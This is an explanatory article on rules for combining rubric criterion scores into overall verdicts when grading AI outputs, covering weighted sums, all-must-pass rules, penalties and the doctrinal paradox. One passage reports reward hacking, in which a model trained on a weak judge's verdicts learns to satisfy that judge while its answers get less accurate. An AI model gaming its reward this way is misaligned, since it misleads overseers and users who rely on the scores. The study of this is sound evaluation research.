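# Combining criterion scores into an overall verdict when grading AI outputs with a rubric

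## What rubric grading produces and what has to be combined

In rubric grading, a grader checks a piece of work against a written list of criteria, one at a time, instead of marking it on general impression. Teachers have long graded essays this way. Researchers and developers now apply the method to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because much of what people ask of these systems has no answer key. For example, it is harder for a program to check whether a reply to a medical question is safe to act on than to check a sum or run a piece of code.

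*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria, each of which a grader can verify independently of the rest. The judge is whoever does the grading, either a human rater or an LLM instructed to grade. A criterion verdict is the judge's answer on one criterion. In the simplest case it is "met" or "not met", but *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for rubric grading, also allows ordered levels, unordered categories and "cannot assess". The overall verdict is the final judgement on the whole output, such as pass or fail, safe or unsafe, or a total score. Forty criterion verdicts may diagnose an output very well, but someone has to combine them into an overall verdict before anyone can use them to rank models, block a release or train a model.

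### Why graders split quality into criteria

A judge who forms a general impression of an answer tends to let it affect every other judgement, which psychologists call a halo effect. Rao and Callison-Burch give this as a reason to put each criterion to the judge separately. Separate verdicts also let an evaluator measure how reliable each criterion is, and they let a developer see what to fix, which an overall score of 6 out of 10 does not. A large example is HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how models handle health conversations, in which Chen and colleagues count 48,562 yes-or-no criteria written by physicians.

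The case against splitting a judgment into criteria is that some of what makes work good is hard to list in advance. *JudgmentBench* (2026) tested this on legal work. The researchers had an LLM write documents for 30 tasks at three intended levels of quality. Practising lawyers then scored the documents for some tasks with expert-written rubrics and compared the documents for other tasks in pairs. The mean rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for the pairwise comparisons and 0.150 for the rubric scores, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

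This result is bad for rubrics, but it has two possible explanations that the design cannot fully separate. Lawyers may recognise persuasive force or strategic judgement that no criterion covers, or people may find it easier to compare two things than to score one. The researchers also produced the quality levels by asking for more or less "nuance", "judgment" and "analytical depth", which are hard to capture in a checklist. They still recommend rubrics where someone needs to know why an output fell short. Relatedly, Chen and colleagues report that on tasks where completeness matters, a judge who reads the whole answer with a detailed rubric can do better than one who rules on each item separately, because a large omission is harder to see item by item.

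### The table of verdicts

Suppose a man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot what he can take for a sore back. The chatbot recommends paracetamol and adds, near the end, that ibuprofen could make him bleed. Five judges grade the answer on three criteria: whether it is factually correct, whether it gives the needed warning about ibuprofen, and whether it suits the reader.

| | Factually correct | Gives the needed warning | Suits the reader |
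|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | met | met | met |
| Judge 2 | met | met | met |
| Judge 3 | not met | met | met |
| Judge 4 | met | not met | met |
| Judge 5 | met | met | not met |

Judge 3 says the answer should have mentioned that long, regular use of paracetamol can strengthen warfarin's effect, and counts the omission as an error. Judge 4 finds the warning too weak to be effective. Judge 5 thinks the vocabulary is too difficult for the man. Each objection is reasonable, but the other four judges aren't persuaded by it.

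Scattered dissent of this kind is common. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 criterion verdicts from 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, where a case is one response graded on one criterion. Which physician did the grading accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, so the disagreement does not come mainly from a few harsh graders. Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad responses and disagreed on borderline ones. Part of this pattern follows automatically from measuring quality with the same verdicts, but the pattern remained, though weaker, when each case was excluded from its own quality measure.

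Real tables are also larger than this one, and often have few graders per case. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical models, two groups of physicians grade 23 model runs on 250 cases, with up to 30 criterion verdicts per response. In the HealthBench data, the median case has only two graders, so a majority vote would often tie.

The five judges and three criteria above give fifteen criterion verdicts. Getting from fifteen to one takes two reductions. One runs across the criteria and turns three verdicts into a judgement on the answer. The other runs across the judges and turns five opinions into one. Call the first *f* and the second *g*. Here *f* is the decision rule, the stated function from criterion verdicts to an overall verdict, and *g* is a method of pooling judges, such as majority vote. An evaluator can apply them in either order:

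- The premise-based procedure pools the judges on each criterion and then applies the decision rule: *f*(*g*(column 1), *g*(column 2), *g*(column 3)).
- The conclusion-based procedure lets each judge reach an overall verdict and then pools those: *g*(*f*(row 1), …, *f*(row 5)).

Under majority voting and a rule that any unmet criterion fails the answer, the two procedures give opposite verdicts on this table. Legal scholars named this kind of case the doctrinal paradox.

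The table doesn't specify either function. For *g*, the *Autorubric* software offers a majority vote, a weighted vote, a requirement of unanimity, and a rule that one judge's vote is enough. People forget *f* more easily because a list of criteria looks like a complete instruction. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) show that the list is incomplete by comparing two replies to a question about how to get to campus. One reply names two ways to travel and mentions the cost, while the other picks a single way and is short. If naming two ways and mentioning the cost carry most of the weight, the first reply wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If picking one way and being short carry most of the weight, it loses by the same margin. The rubric permits both weightings, so even flawless criterion verdicts don't determine the winner.

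### What the overall verdict is for

How much a wrong verdict matters depends on what happens to it next. Suppose the judges wrongly credit the warning in the warfarin answer.

If the verdict feeds a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions for comparing models, a single wrong verdict has almost no effect. The score is an average over many answers, so random errors largely cancel. A judge that is too lenient with every model also does little harm to the ranking. Rao and Callison-Burch had two LLM judges grade three research assistants on 65 questions with 931 criteria. OpenAI's assistant scored 0.620 with one judge and 0.771 with the other, but both judges put the three systems in the same order. Errors that favour one system over another do bias the comparison. In the same study, the top system's lead over the second was statistically significant with only one of the judges. *Scaling Clinical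 Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) gives further reason for caution, because three leading commercial models disagreed when they scored the same medical responses against the same rubric, and how well each model matched physicians varied by task.

In a release or safety decision, such an average can't hide errors, because someone has to decide whether this system goes out or whether this answer reaches the man with the sore back. Missing a danger that then reaches users is much worse than the delay or second look a false alarm causes. *InvisibleBench* (2025), a test for AI systems that support caregivers, reflects this difference by automatically failing a system for certain failures, whatever its other scores. For crisis detection, it also samples the LLM judge five times so that an unstable verdict can go to a human. Coarse grades are enough for a release decision, though, because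 the difference between a good answer and an excellent one matters little if both are safe.

The remaining use is training. In reinforcement learning, each answer a model produces receives a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make highly rewarded kinds of answer more likely. When the reward comes from a rubric, the overall verdict is the reward.

During training, wrongly crediting a warning teaches the model that a faint line near the end is enough, and the mistake spreads to later answers. To measure this effect, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on medical questions using verdicts from GPT-4o-mini, a fairly weak judge, and had a panel of three stronger LLMs check those verdicts. At regular intervals, they measured what share of the criteria newly credited by the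 weak judge the whole panel rejected. That share rose from 39% to 65% over training, whereas with a better judge it stayed between 15% and 21%. A judge's error rate on ordinary answers before training is therefore a poor guide to its error rate on answers from a model trained on its verdicts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) calls it reward hacking when a model learns to cater to the preferences of its training judge.

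Training also needs finer grades than a release decision does. If every answer to a question gets the same failing grade, the rewards don't show which answer to prefer.

### Why the criteria and the overall verdict can disagree

The overall verdict sometimes contradicts the criterion verdicts. Three different faults can cause this, and each needs a different fix.

One source of the conflict is combining judges, which can produce it even when each judge is careful and consistent, as in the warfarin table. Judges' agreement on individual criteria can also differ from their agreement on the total. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of grading students' written responses, human raters disagreed on most of the economics criteria but agreed better on the overall score. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) found a wider gap for Korean essays. On a scale where 1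 is perfect, agreement was .821 for the total score and .231 for the natural Korean phrasing criterion. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that agreement within panels of LLMs also depends heavily on which safety criterion they are grading.

A rubric can also omit something that matters. Suppose the man had mentioned that the pain began after a fall. A good answer would then send him to a doctor, because a fall is more dangerous for someone on a blood thinner, but the table has no column for that advice. All fifteen verdicts could be "met" even though the answer was bad. The table doesn't show this omission, so evaluators have to look for it by grading the same outputs without the rubric.

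Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel of strong LLMs compare a model trained under the better judge with the original model. When the panel graded by the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical prompts. When it graded without the rubric, it preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but also less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric weight in the sample they analysed rewarded the presence of something, and under 9% went to checking truth or penalising faults. The panel's judgement without the rubric is not a gold standard, and Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence on the cause as correlational. But a better way of pooling the votes would not have removed a reversal of that size.

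The last source is a judge who does not follow its own criterion verdicts. Judge 2 marks all three criteria "met" but gives an overall verdict of "fail". This conflict lies within a single row, and it can only arise when the judge gives the overall verdict directly (a stated verdict), not when the verdict is derived using the decision rule (a computed verdict). *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure of it called schematic adherence, which is the share of the variation in a judge's overall verdicts that its criterion verdicts can explain. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) describes the calculation as a regression of the overall verdicts on the criterion scores, and cites values from 0.10 for one model to 0.74 for another.

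A careful judge can also get a low value. The regression lets criteria interact only in pairs, so a judge who fails every answer that misses even one of three criteria would get less than a perfect score. Judge 2 may also have noticed the fall. In that case the overall verdict is better than the criterion verdicts, and the rubric needs another criterion. If Judge 2 can give no such reason, it is better for the evaluator to compute the overall verdict than to keep asking for one.

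## Writing the rule that turns criterion verdicts into an overall verdict

An evaluator has to write a decision rule before computing an overall verdict. The choice of rule is easiest to see with a single judge. Judge 4 accepted the warfarin answer's facts and language but found the ibuprofen warning too weak. Suppose Judge 4 also scores each criterion from 0 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as "met", and gives 0.9 for factual correctness, 0.3 for the warning and 0.8 for suiting the reader.

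### Six rules applied to one answer

In the table, *v* is a yes-or-no verdict (1 for met, 0 for not met), *s* is a score from 0 to 1, and *n* is the number of criteria. The weights *w* add up to 1, and the cut-off *c* is 0.65.

| Decision rule | The answer passes if | Judge 4's result | Overall verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-must-pass | *v*₁ × *v*₂ × … × *v*ₙ = 1 | 0 | fail |
| Any-one-suffices | max(*v*₁, …, *v*ₙ) = 1 | 1 | pass |
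| Minimum count, *k* = 2 | *v*₁ + … + *v*ₙ ≥ *k* | 2 | pass |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | *w*₁*s*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ ≥ *c* | 0.67 | pass |
| Weighted sum, half the weight on the warning | same formula | 0.58 | fail |
| Minimum | min(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ) ≥ *c* | 0.30 | fail |
| Geometric mean | (*s*₁ × … × *s*ₙ)^(1/*n*) ≥ *c* | 0.60 | fail |

The answer and the judge's opinion of it stay the same in every row, but the verdict changes.

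The first three rules are all minimum counts, with *k* = *n* for all-must-pass and *k* = 1 for any-one-suffices. Any-one-suffices is too lax for grading a whole answer, but it suits a requirement that an answer can meet in several ways, such as telling the man to ask either a doctor or a pharmacist. The last three rules produce a number, which is the overall verdict if there is no cut-off.

Medical benchmarks use several of these rules. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports results from five benchmarks on a common scale of 0 to 100. Two of them are PhysicianBench, which gives a model credit for a case only if it passes every checkpoint, and HealthBench Professional, which gives partial credit. A score of 60 on PhysicianBench means that the model passed every checkpoint in 60% of cases, while a model could score 60 on HealthBench Professional without a single flawless answer.

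*ClinConsensus* requires a minimum number of met criteria and gives credit for each one above it. Its designers objected that an average rewards answers that pick up scattered points while omitting a key safety check. An answer that meets *m* of the 30 criteria scores max(0, *m* − 9)/21, so it earns nothing until it meets ten. To find that threshold, they had physicians write answers to 285 cases and other physicians grade them. The answers met 10.19 criteria on average, but the median was 9, so at least half of them would score zero.

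Eleven leading models met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria but scored 17.8% to 32.9% under the threshold rule. Much of this gap comes from how the scores are calculated, since an answer that meets 15 of 30 criteria has met 50% of them but scores 29% under the threshold rule. An answer can reach the threshold by meeting any ten criteria, and the designers say it is not a safety threshold.

### When strength on one criterion can offset weakness on another

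A rule is compensatory if a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. The weighted sum is the clearest example. All-must-pass and the minimum are non-compensatory. Under the minimum, the warfarin answer's overall score stays at 0.3 until its warning improves, even if the answer becomes clearer and more accurate.

The geometric mean lies between the two. If Judge 4 raised both other scores to 1, the geometric mean would rise from 0.60 to 0.67 and the answer would pass. But improving the weakest score helps most. Raising the warning from 0.3 to 0.4 lifts the geometric mean to 0.66, while raising suitability from 0.8 to 0.9 lifts it only to 0.62. In an equally weighted sum, both changes would raise the total by the same amount.

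In *Add or Multiply?* (2014), a tutorial on ranking options by several criteria, Tofallis recommends multiplying, partly for this reason. He also points out that adding requires putting the criteria on comparable scales first, and that different ways of doing so produce markedly different rankings. Multiplying avoids this problem if the scales differ only by a constant factor, because the factor changes every product in the same proportion. It doesn't help if the scales start at different points. For example, converting a 1-to-5 rating to a 0-to-1 score turns the lowest rating into zero, so any answer with that rating gets a product of zero.

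Schools also have to choose a rule for combining scores when they select pupils for gifted programmes. In *Combining Scores in Multiple-Criteria Assessment Systems*, McBee, Peters and Waterman (2014) compared "and", "or" and "mean" rules for this purpose. With the same cut-off throughout, every pupil who passes under "and" also passes under "mean", and every pupil who passes under "mean" also passes under "or". The choice of rule therefore affects how many pupils get in.

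The choice of rule also affects what kind of mistake examiners make. Yocarini (2019), in *Testing in Higher Education*, used data from psychology students in Rotterdam to simulate students who take 8 or 12 tests, graded from 1 to 10. Each simulated student had a true ability on each test and an observed grade raised or lowered by chance. She compared each rule's decisions on the observed grades with its decisions on the true abilities. The results below are averages over many conditions.

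| Students pass if | Qualified students who fail | Unqualified students who pass | All wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| their average is at least 5.5 | 2% | 62% | 6% |
| every grade is at least 5.5 | 31% | 21% | 24% |
| their average is at least 6.5 | 5% | 44% | 23% |
| every grade is at least 6.5 | 42% | 7% | 10% |

Requiring a pass on every test turns away far more qualified students and lets through far fewer unqualified ones than requiring a minimum average. The last column can hide this trade-off. Unqualified students are so rare that a required average of 5.5 gets only 6% of all decisions wrong, even though most unqualified students pass. A safety evaluator who reports only overall accuracy can likewise miss that most unsafe outputs pass when unsafe outputs are rare.

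These figures measure how reliably examiners can apply each standard, not which standard is right. They also include conditions in which students could retake tests, which lets more unqualified students pass. Regrading only the outputs that fail would have a similar effect.

Yocarini also tested mixed rules, such as the one in her university's psychology programme, which required an average of 6 with no grade below 4. Under that rule, 12% of qualified students failed and 41% of unqualified students passed, compared with 3% and 55% when only the average counted. A low floor therefore stops some unqualified students but also fails a moderate number of qualified ones.

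Some compensation can also be justified when every requirement is essential. Yocarini credits the psychometrician Frederic Lord with showing in 1962 that separate cut-offs are not the best rule for noisy scores, even if they are the right rule for true scores. Suppose the evidence makes it 80% likely that an answer meets each of two requirements. If the two are independent, the chance that it meets both is 64%. For a second answer with probabilities of 99% and 70%, the chance is 69%, so it is more likely to meet both even though its weaker requirement is less certain. However, confidence about one requirement can only offset uncertainty about another. If the judge is nearly sure that the warning is missing, the answer should fail however confident the judge is about the rest.

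Yocarini advises allowing compensation within groups of highly correlated courses, and allowing less as courses become more specialised. In the warfarin rubric, an evaluator might let clear wording offset an awkward layout, but letting it offset a missing warning is much harder to defend.

### Most criteria met, and the answer still fails

A longer rubric for the warfarin question might have ten criteria. An answer could meet nine of them, such as naming paracetamol, giving a correct dose, and being polite and well organised, but never mention ibuprofen. A judge could mark those nine criteria "met" and still fail the answer without being inconsistent, because the man might take ibuprofen and bleed.

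This answer fails under all-must-pass and under the minimum. It passes under a minimum count unless *k* is 10, and an equally weighted sum gives it 0.9. In general, an answer that earns full credit on every criterion except *i*, and none on *i*, has a weighted sum of 1 − *w*ᵢ, so it fails only if *w*ᵢ is greater than 1 − *c*. If the cut-off *c* is 0.7, the warning needs more than 30% of the total weight to make the answer fail, which leaves less than 70% for the other nine criteria. The alternative is to make the warning a gate, a criterion whose failure cancels or caps the credit from the others.

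The geometric mean gives only limited protection here. It is zero if the warning scores 0, but if the answer contains a weak warning worth 0.3 and scores 1 on the other nine criteria, the mean is 0.89. Adding more criteria reduces the effect of a single low score, unless that score is zero.

The average number of criteria met doesn't determine the share of outputs that pass. Suppose an output must meet all ten criteria to pass, and a model's outputs meet nine on average. If every output misses exactly one criterion, none pass. But if one output in ten misses every criterion and the rest miss none, 90% pass.

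### How criterion errors build up

All-must-pass has a serious practical weakness because one mistaken "not met" is enough to reject a good answer. Suppose a sound answer deserves "met" on all ten criteria, and the judge wrongly fails it on each criterion 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, meaning that one error makes another no more or less likely, the answer passes all ten with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the rule rejects about 40% of sound answers. With three criteria it would reject 14%, and with thirty it would reject 79%. To reject only 5% of sound answers with ten criteria, the judge could wrongly fail each criterion only about 0.5% of the time.

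The 40% figure assumes that the judge's errors are independent. The share of sound answers that fail could range from 5%, if the errors always fell on the same answers, to 50%, if no two errors ever fell on the same answer. A judge who misreads one passage will often get several related criteria wrong, so the true figure may be below 40%.

A 5% error rate may be optimistic, however. *LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI systems that research questions on the web, compared eleven configurations of LLM judges with human labels on 402 criteria. The best configuration agreed with the humans 84% of the time. The other 16% includes both wrong passes and wrong fails, but if the judge wrongly failed 16% of the criteria that deserved a pass, an all-must-pass rule with ten criteria would reject 83% of sound answers. Running the same judge three times gave identical verdicts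 on 98.8% of the criteria, and taking the majority vote raised accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

The opposite error is a missed violation. Suppose an answer fails one criterion, and the judge overlooks that failure 5% of the time. The answer passes only if the judge misses the violation and also makes no false objection to the other nine criteria, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.95^9, or about 3%. The drop from 5% to 3% is accidental, because it comes from false objections that stop some bad answers for the wrong reason.

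Suppose that 900 of 1,000 answers are sound and 100 contain one violation. The all-must-pass rule lets through about 3 of the bad answers and rejects the other 97, but it also rejects 361 sound ones. Nearly four in five of the rejected answers are therefore sound.

With the same judge, a rule that requires an answer to meet at least eight of the ten criteria would wrongly reject only about 1% of sound answers, but it would also pass 93% of answers with one violation. Passing them is right if the violation is a clumsy sentence, but dangerous if it is the missing ibuprofen warning.

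Judges can also miss some faults far more often than others. Rao and Callison-Burch found that one LLM judge recognised 70% of the replies that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long. Suppose an answer violates one of ten criteria, and the judge misses that kind of violation 86% of the time. If the judge also wrongly fails 5% of the other nine criteria, the answer has a 54% chance of passing all ten. The judge needs to get better at recognising that fault, and adding criteria to the rubric wouldn't fix the problem.

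### Negative criteria and HealthBench's score

So far, every criterion has described something good. A rubric can also list faults and subtract points for them, as OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) does. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out its scoring method. Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points, excluding zero. On a negative criterion, "met" means that the fault is present. The score is:

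score = (points on all criteria marked "met") ÷ (total of the positive points available)

Dividing by the available positive points, called normalisation, makes 1 the best possible score for every conversation, however many criteria it has. The benchmark's overall score is then an average in which each conversation counts equally.

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) show the effect of a penalty in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*. In their example, a clinician asks about a haemophilia patient who is still bleeding and whose blood pressure is falling. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the clinician within the first two sentences to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for specific dosing, and deducts 10 for failing to direct the clinician to emergency help at all. The chatbot mentioned fluids but gave no specific dose and never said to call for help, so it earned 7 − 10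 = −3 points out of a possible 25, a score of −0.12.

Accounts differ on how to handle negative scores. In Ravichandran and colleagues' version of the method, each response's score is clipped to between 0 and 1, which would turn −0.12 into 0. The *Bilevel Data Selection* paper allows a conversation's score to be negative, and *InclusionMed* clips only the final mean when it uses HealthBench Professional. If the chatbot's other answer scored 0.60, its average would be 0.30 with each response's score clipped and 0.24 otherwise.

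Clipping each answer's score at zero can also give a useless answer and a dangerous one the same score. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark for Saudi dialect and culture, keeps negative scores for this reason. It argues that a wrong answer with added fabrications is actively misleading, which is worse than unhelpful. *NPCBench* (2026), a benchmark on cancers of the nasopharynx, instead sets a floor of zero. It offers 10 points per question and deducts 2 for a major error and 1 for a minor one, so an answer that meets every positive requirement but contains one major error still gets 8.

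The effect of a penalty also depends on how many positive points the rubric offers. Suppose the chatbot tells the man that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin and loses 10 points, the most HealthBench allows for one criterion. If the rubric offers 20 positive points, the answer's score falls by 0.5. If it offers 100, the score falls by only 0.1. An evaluator who adds ten criteria that award points for tone and layout therefore reduces the dangerous claim's effect on the score, even though the penalty is still 10 points.

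Faults can also come in degrees. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*, have a judge rate each criterion from 0 (absent) to 4 (fully present). In their worked example, two positive criteria with weights of 10 and 5 get ratings of 4 and 2. Multiplying each weight by its rating gives 50 of 60 possible units, a score of 83.3. A fault with a weight of −10 and a rating of 3 subtracts 30 units, which lowers the score to 33.3.

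A rubric that lists only faults has no positive points to divide by. For these rubrics, Rao and Callison-Burch's software starts the score at 1 and subtracts the penalty weight of the faults found in the output, divided by the total penalty weight.

### Criteria that do not apply or that the judge cannot assess

A criterion about adjusting the dose for children doesn't apply when the question is about an adult with a sore back. Counting it as unmet would lower the answer's score for leaving out something irrelevant, and counting it as met would add points the answer didn't earn. The usual solution is to leave the criterion out of both the points earned and the points available.

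*Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) divides 100 points equally among the criteria that apply. In one example, seven criteria applied. The response fully met one, earned half credit on three and omitted what the other three required, so it scored (100 ÷ 7) × 2.5 = 35.7. If the judge had marked those last three "not applicable", the same response would have scored (100 ÷ 4) × 2.5 = 62.5. When the question alone makes clear which criteria apply, evaluators should therefore settle this before the judge sees the response.

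"Cannot assess" means that the criterion does apply, but the judge lacks the information to decide. Suppose the warfarin answer gets "met" for correctness and for the warning, but the judge can't tell whether it suits the man because nothing in the chat shows how well he reads. Rao and Callison-Burch's software lets the evaluator skip such a criterion, give it zero or partial credit, or treat it as a failure. With equal weights, skipping it gives the answer a score of 1.0, half credit gives 0.83 and zero gives 0.67.

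A simple way to handle an unknown criterion is to compute the overall verdict twice, once with the criterion met and once with it unmet. At a cut-off of 0.65, the answer passes both times, so nobody needs to determine whether the criterion is met. Under all-must-pass, the two verdicts differ, so a person should check the criterion. If the answer had failed another criterion, it would fail under all-must-pass either way.

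Skipping can have odd results when a rubric includes penalties. If the judge can't assess any of the positive criteria, only the penalties remain, and Rao and Callison-Burch's formula gives a perfect 1 to any answer with no detected faults.

The rule also needs to cover technical failures, such as unreadable output from the judge. *ClinConsensus* treats this as "not met", which is cautious because all its criteria describe something good. In HealthBench, the same default would be lenient on negative criteria, where "not met" means the fault is absent.

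### Criteria that count one virtue twice

Suppose the warfarin rubric had five criteria, and three of them were that the answer mentions the danger of ibuprofen, that it warns against a common painkiller that interacts with warfarin, and that it tells the man about bleeding. A single sentence could satisfy all three. In an equally weighted sum, that sentence would be worth 60% of the score, even though nobody had decided to give it that much weight. Wang and colleagues require the criteria in their benchmark to be non-redundant.

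The harm from overlapping criteria depends on the rule. In a weighted sum or a minimum count, a duplicate criterion credits the same quality twice, and in a geometric mean it gives the same score extra influence. Under all-must-pass, an exact duplicate makes no difference if the judge is perfect, because an answer that meets one copy also meets the other. If the judge is imperfect, the duplicate adds another chance that it will wrongly mark the criterion "not met".

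Two criteria can be distinct even if good answers tend to meet both. Good answers to the warfarin question will usually be accurate and clear, but an answer can easily be one without the other. To test for overlap, an evaluator can try to write an answer that meets the first criterion and fails the second, then one that does the reverse. If neither answer is possible, the evaluator should merge the criteria.

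The haemophilia rubric shows that some overlap can be useful. An answer that never tells the clinician to call for help is penalised under two criteria, missing 10 points on one and losing 10 on the other. An answer that gives the instruction late misses the first 10 points but doesn't lose the second 10. With everything else as in the chatbot's answer, the score would be 0.68 for an early instruction, 0.28 for a late one and −0.12 for none. Together, the two criteria form a three-step scale, with 20 of the rubric's points depending on a single instruction.

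## Pooling several judges by criterion or by overall verdict: the doctrinal paradox

Pooling the judges' decisions on each criterion (the premise-based procedure) and pooling their overall verdicts (the conclusion-based procedure) can give opposite results, even when every judge applies the decision rule correctly. Legal scholars studied this problem in courts where several judges decide a case together.

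### The contract case

Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager wrote about the problem in 1986 and in 1993 illustrated it with a contract dispute. List and Pettit (2002) use the same case in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. The defendant is legally liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. Three judges vote as follows.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
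| Judge A | yes | no | no |
| Judge B | no | yes | no |
| Judge C | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every judge has followed the law. If the court counts the votes on liability, the defendant is not liable, by two votes to one. If it counts the votes on contract and on breach, then applies the law to the results, the defendant is liable. Kornhauser and Sager named this the doctrinal paradox, after the legal doctrine that connects the issues to the verdict. *A General Method for Deciding about Logically Constrained Issues* (Camps, Mora and Saumell, 2010) quotes Kornhauser and Sager's admission that they had "no clear understanding" of how a court should proceed.

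The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* mentions two writers who noticed similar problems earlier, the French mathematician Poisson in 1837 and the Italian legal theorist Vacca in 1921. In 1952 Georges Guilbaud connected the problem to the Marquis de Condorcet's election paradox, in which one majority can prefer *x* to *y*, another *y* to *z*, and a third *z* to *x*. Camps and colleagues report that Guilbaud saw that any logical link between questions makes some combinations of answers impossible, and that "the rule of the majority may very well lead to a forbidden arrangement". In the contract case, the forbidden arrangement is yes, yes, no.

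List and Pettit extended the problem from courts to groups in general. In one of their examples, a promotions committee votes on whether a candidate has the qualifications, has the experience and will work well with colleagues, and also on whether to promote the candidate. This is close to a panel grading with a rubric. Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, suggests that people outside courts rarely run into the problem because they prefer to talk until they agree. Judges who grade an output separately can't settle disagreements this way.

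### The same pattern in the warfarin answer

Judges 1 and 2 marked all three criteria "met" for the warfarin answer. Judges 3, 4 and 5 each marked a different criterion "not met". Suppose the decision rule is all-must-pass.

The premise-based procedure has three steps:

1. Count the votes on each criterion. Correctness, the warning and suitability each get four "met" votes out of five.
2. Take the majority verdict on each criterion, which gives met, met, met.
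3. Apply the decision rule to these pooled verdicts. The answer passes.

The conclusion-based procedure has two:

1. Apply the decision rule to each judge's own criterion verdicts. Judges 1 and 2 pass the answer, and Judges 3, 4 and 5 fail it.
2. Take the majority of the overall verdicts. The answer fails by three votes to two.

The procedures give different verdicts because a different group of judges makes up the majority on each criterion. Only Judges 1 and 2 belong to all three majorities, and they are a minority of the panel.

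The premise-based procedure can contradict even a unanimous verdict. In an example from List and Pettit, three workers decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a safety device. Each thinks the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different condition, so all three vote against the sacrifice, even though every condition has a majority of two to one. Similarly, if Judges 3, 4 and 5 were the whole panel for the warfarin answer, all three would fail it, but the premise-based procedure would pass it.

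Under all-must-pass, the conflict can only go in this direction. Camps and colleagues give a short proof for two criteria, and it works for any number. If more than half of the judges pass an answer, those judges have all marked every criterion "met", so every criterion has a majority. An answer that passes under the conclusion-based procedure therefore always passes under the premise-based one, so the premise-based procedure is more lenient. Under any-one-suffices, the premise-based procedure is stricter. If most judges think an answer meets a particular criterion, those judges all pass it, but a majority can also pass an answer based on different criteria, none of which has a majority. How often the procedures conflict depends on how many judges object and how much their objections overlap.

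The advantage of the premise-based procedure is that the overall verdict always follows from the pooled criterion verdicts, so the panel can explain it. The advantage of the conclusion-based procedure is that most judges agree with the overall verdict, though they may not share a reason for it. If the panel fails the warfarin answer this way and the developer asks what to fix, four of the five judges will say the facts are fine, four will say the warning is fine, and four will say the language is fine. Neither advantage establishes which procedure gives the right verdict more often.

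### The List–Pettit theorem

It would be natural to look for a better method than either procedure. List and Pettit proved that no method can have all of a short list of reasonable properties. They assume at least two judges and at least two criteria, and they count the overall verdict as one more item for the panel to settle. Three of the properties concern how the method treats the judges and the items:

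- **Universal domain:** the method works for every possible combination of verdicts, as long as each judge's own verdicts are complete and logically coherent.
- **Anonymity:** the result stays the same if the judges swap ballots, so no judge counts for more than another.
- **Systematicity:** the panel's verdict on each item depends only on the judges' verdicts on that item, and it depends on them in the same way for every item.

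The other three concern the panel's pooled verdicts:

- **Completeness:** for every item, the panel accepts either the statement or its negation.
- **Consistency:** the panel never accepts both.
- **Deductive closure:** the panel accepts everything that follows logically from what it has already accepted.

The contract case alone shows why these properties conflict. Three statements have two supporters each: "there was a valid contract", "there was a breach", and "the defendant is not liable". Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters matters, so the court has to accept all three statements or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts the law. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept that the defendant is liable. Deductive closure then requires it to accept that there was a valid contract, which is one of the statements it did not accept.

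For larger courts with an odd number of judges, List adds judges in pairs, one who answers yes to every question and one who answers no to all of them, which keeps the three counts equal. For courts with an even number of judges, he uses a tie on liability, which forces the court to accept either both "liable" and "not liable" or neither.

This argument doesn't depend on majority voting, so the theorem also rules out a two-thirds requirement or any other quota that applies equally to every item. The theorem assumes that each judge's own verdicts are perfectly coherent, and less careful judges only make the problem harder.

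List and Pettit say that the premise-based procedure gives up systematicity. The panel votes on each criterion, but the overall verdict follows logically from those results, whatever the judges think of it. They don't say which property the conclusion-based procedure gives up. By their definitions, it gives up completeness, because a panel that fails an output hasn't decided which criteria the output failed. It also gives up systematicity, because the panel counts votes on the overall verdict but not on the criteria.

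Evaluators could publish the majority verdict on each criterion next to the majority overall verdict. For the warfarin answer, the report would list all three criteria as met and the overall verdict as a fail. Such a report gives up deductive closure, and List and Pettit think a group with judgements like these could hardly act on them.

Systematicity is the easiest property to give up. List and Pettit call it demanding, and a rubric already treats its items differently because its decision rule derives the overall verdict from the criteria. List and Pettit warn that people can disagree about which items should come first, but a written decision rule settles most of that disagreement in advance.

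### Other ways to combine the same verdicts

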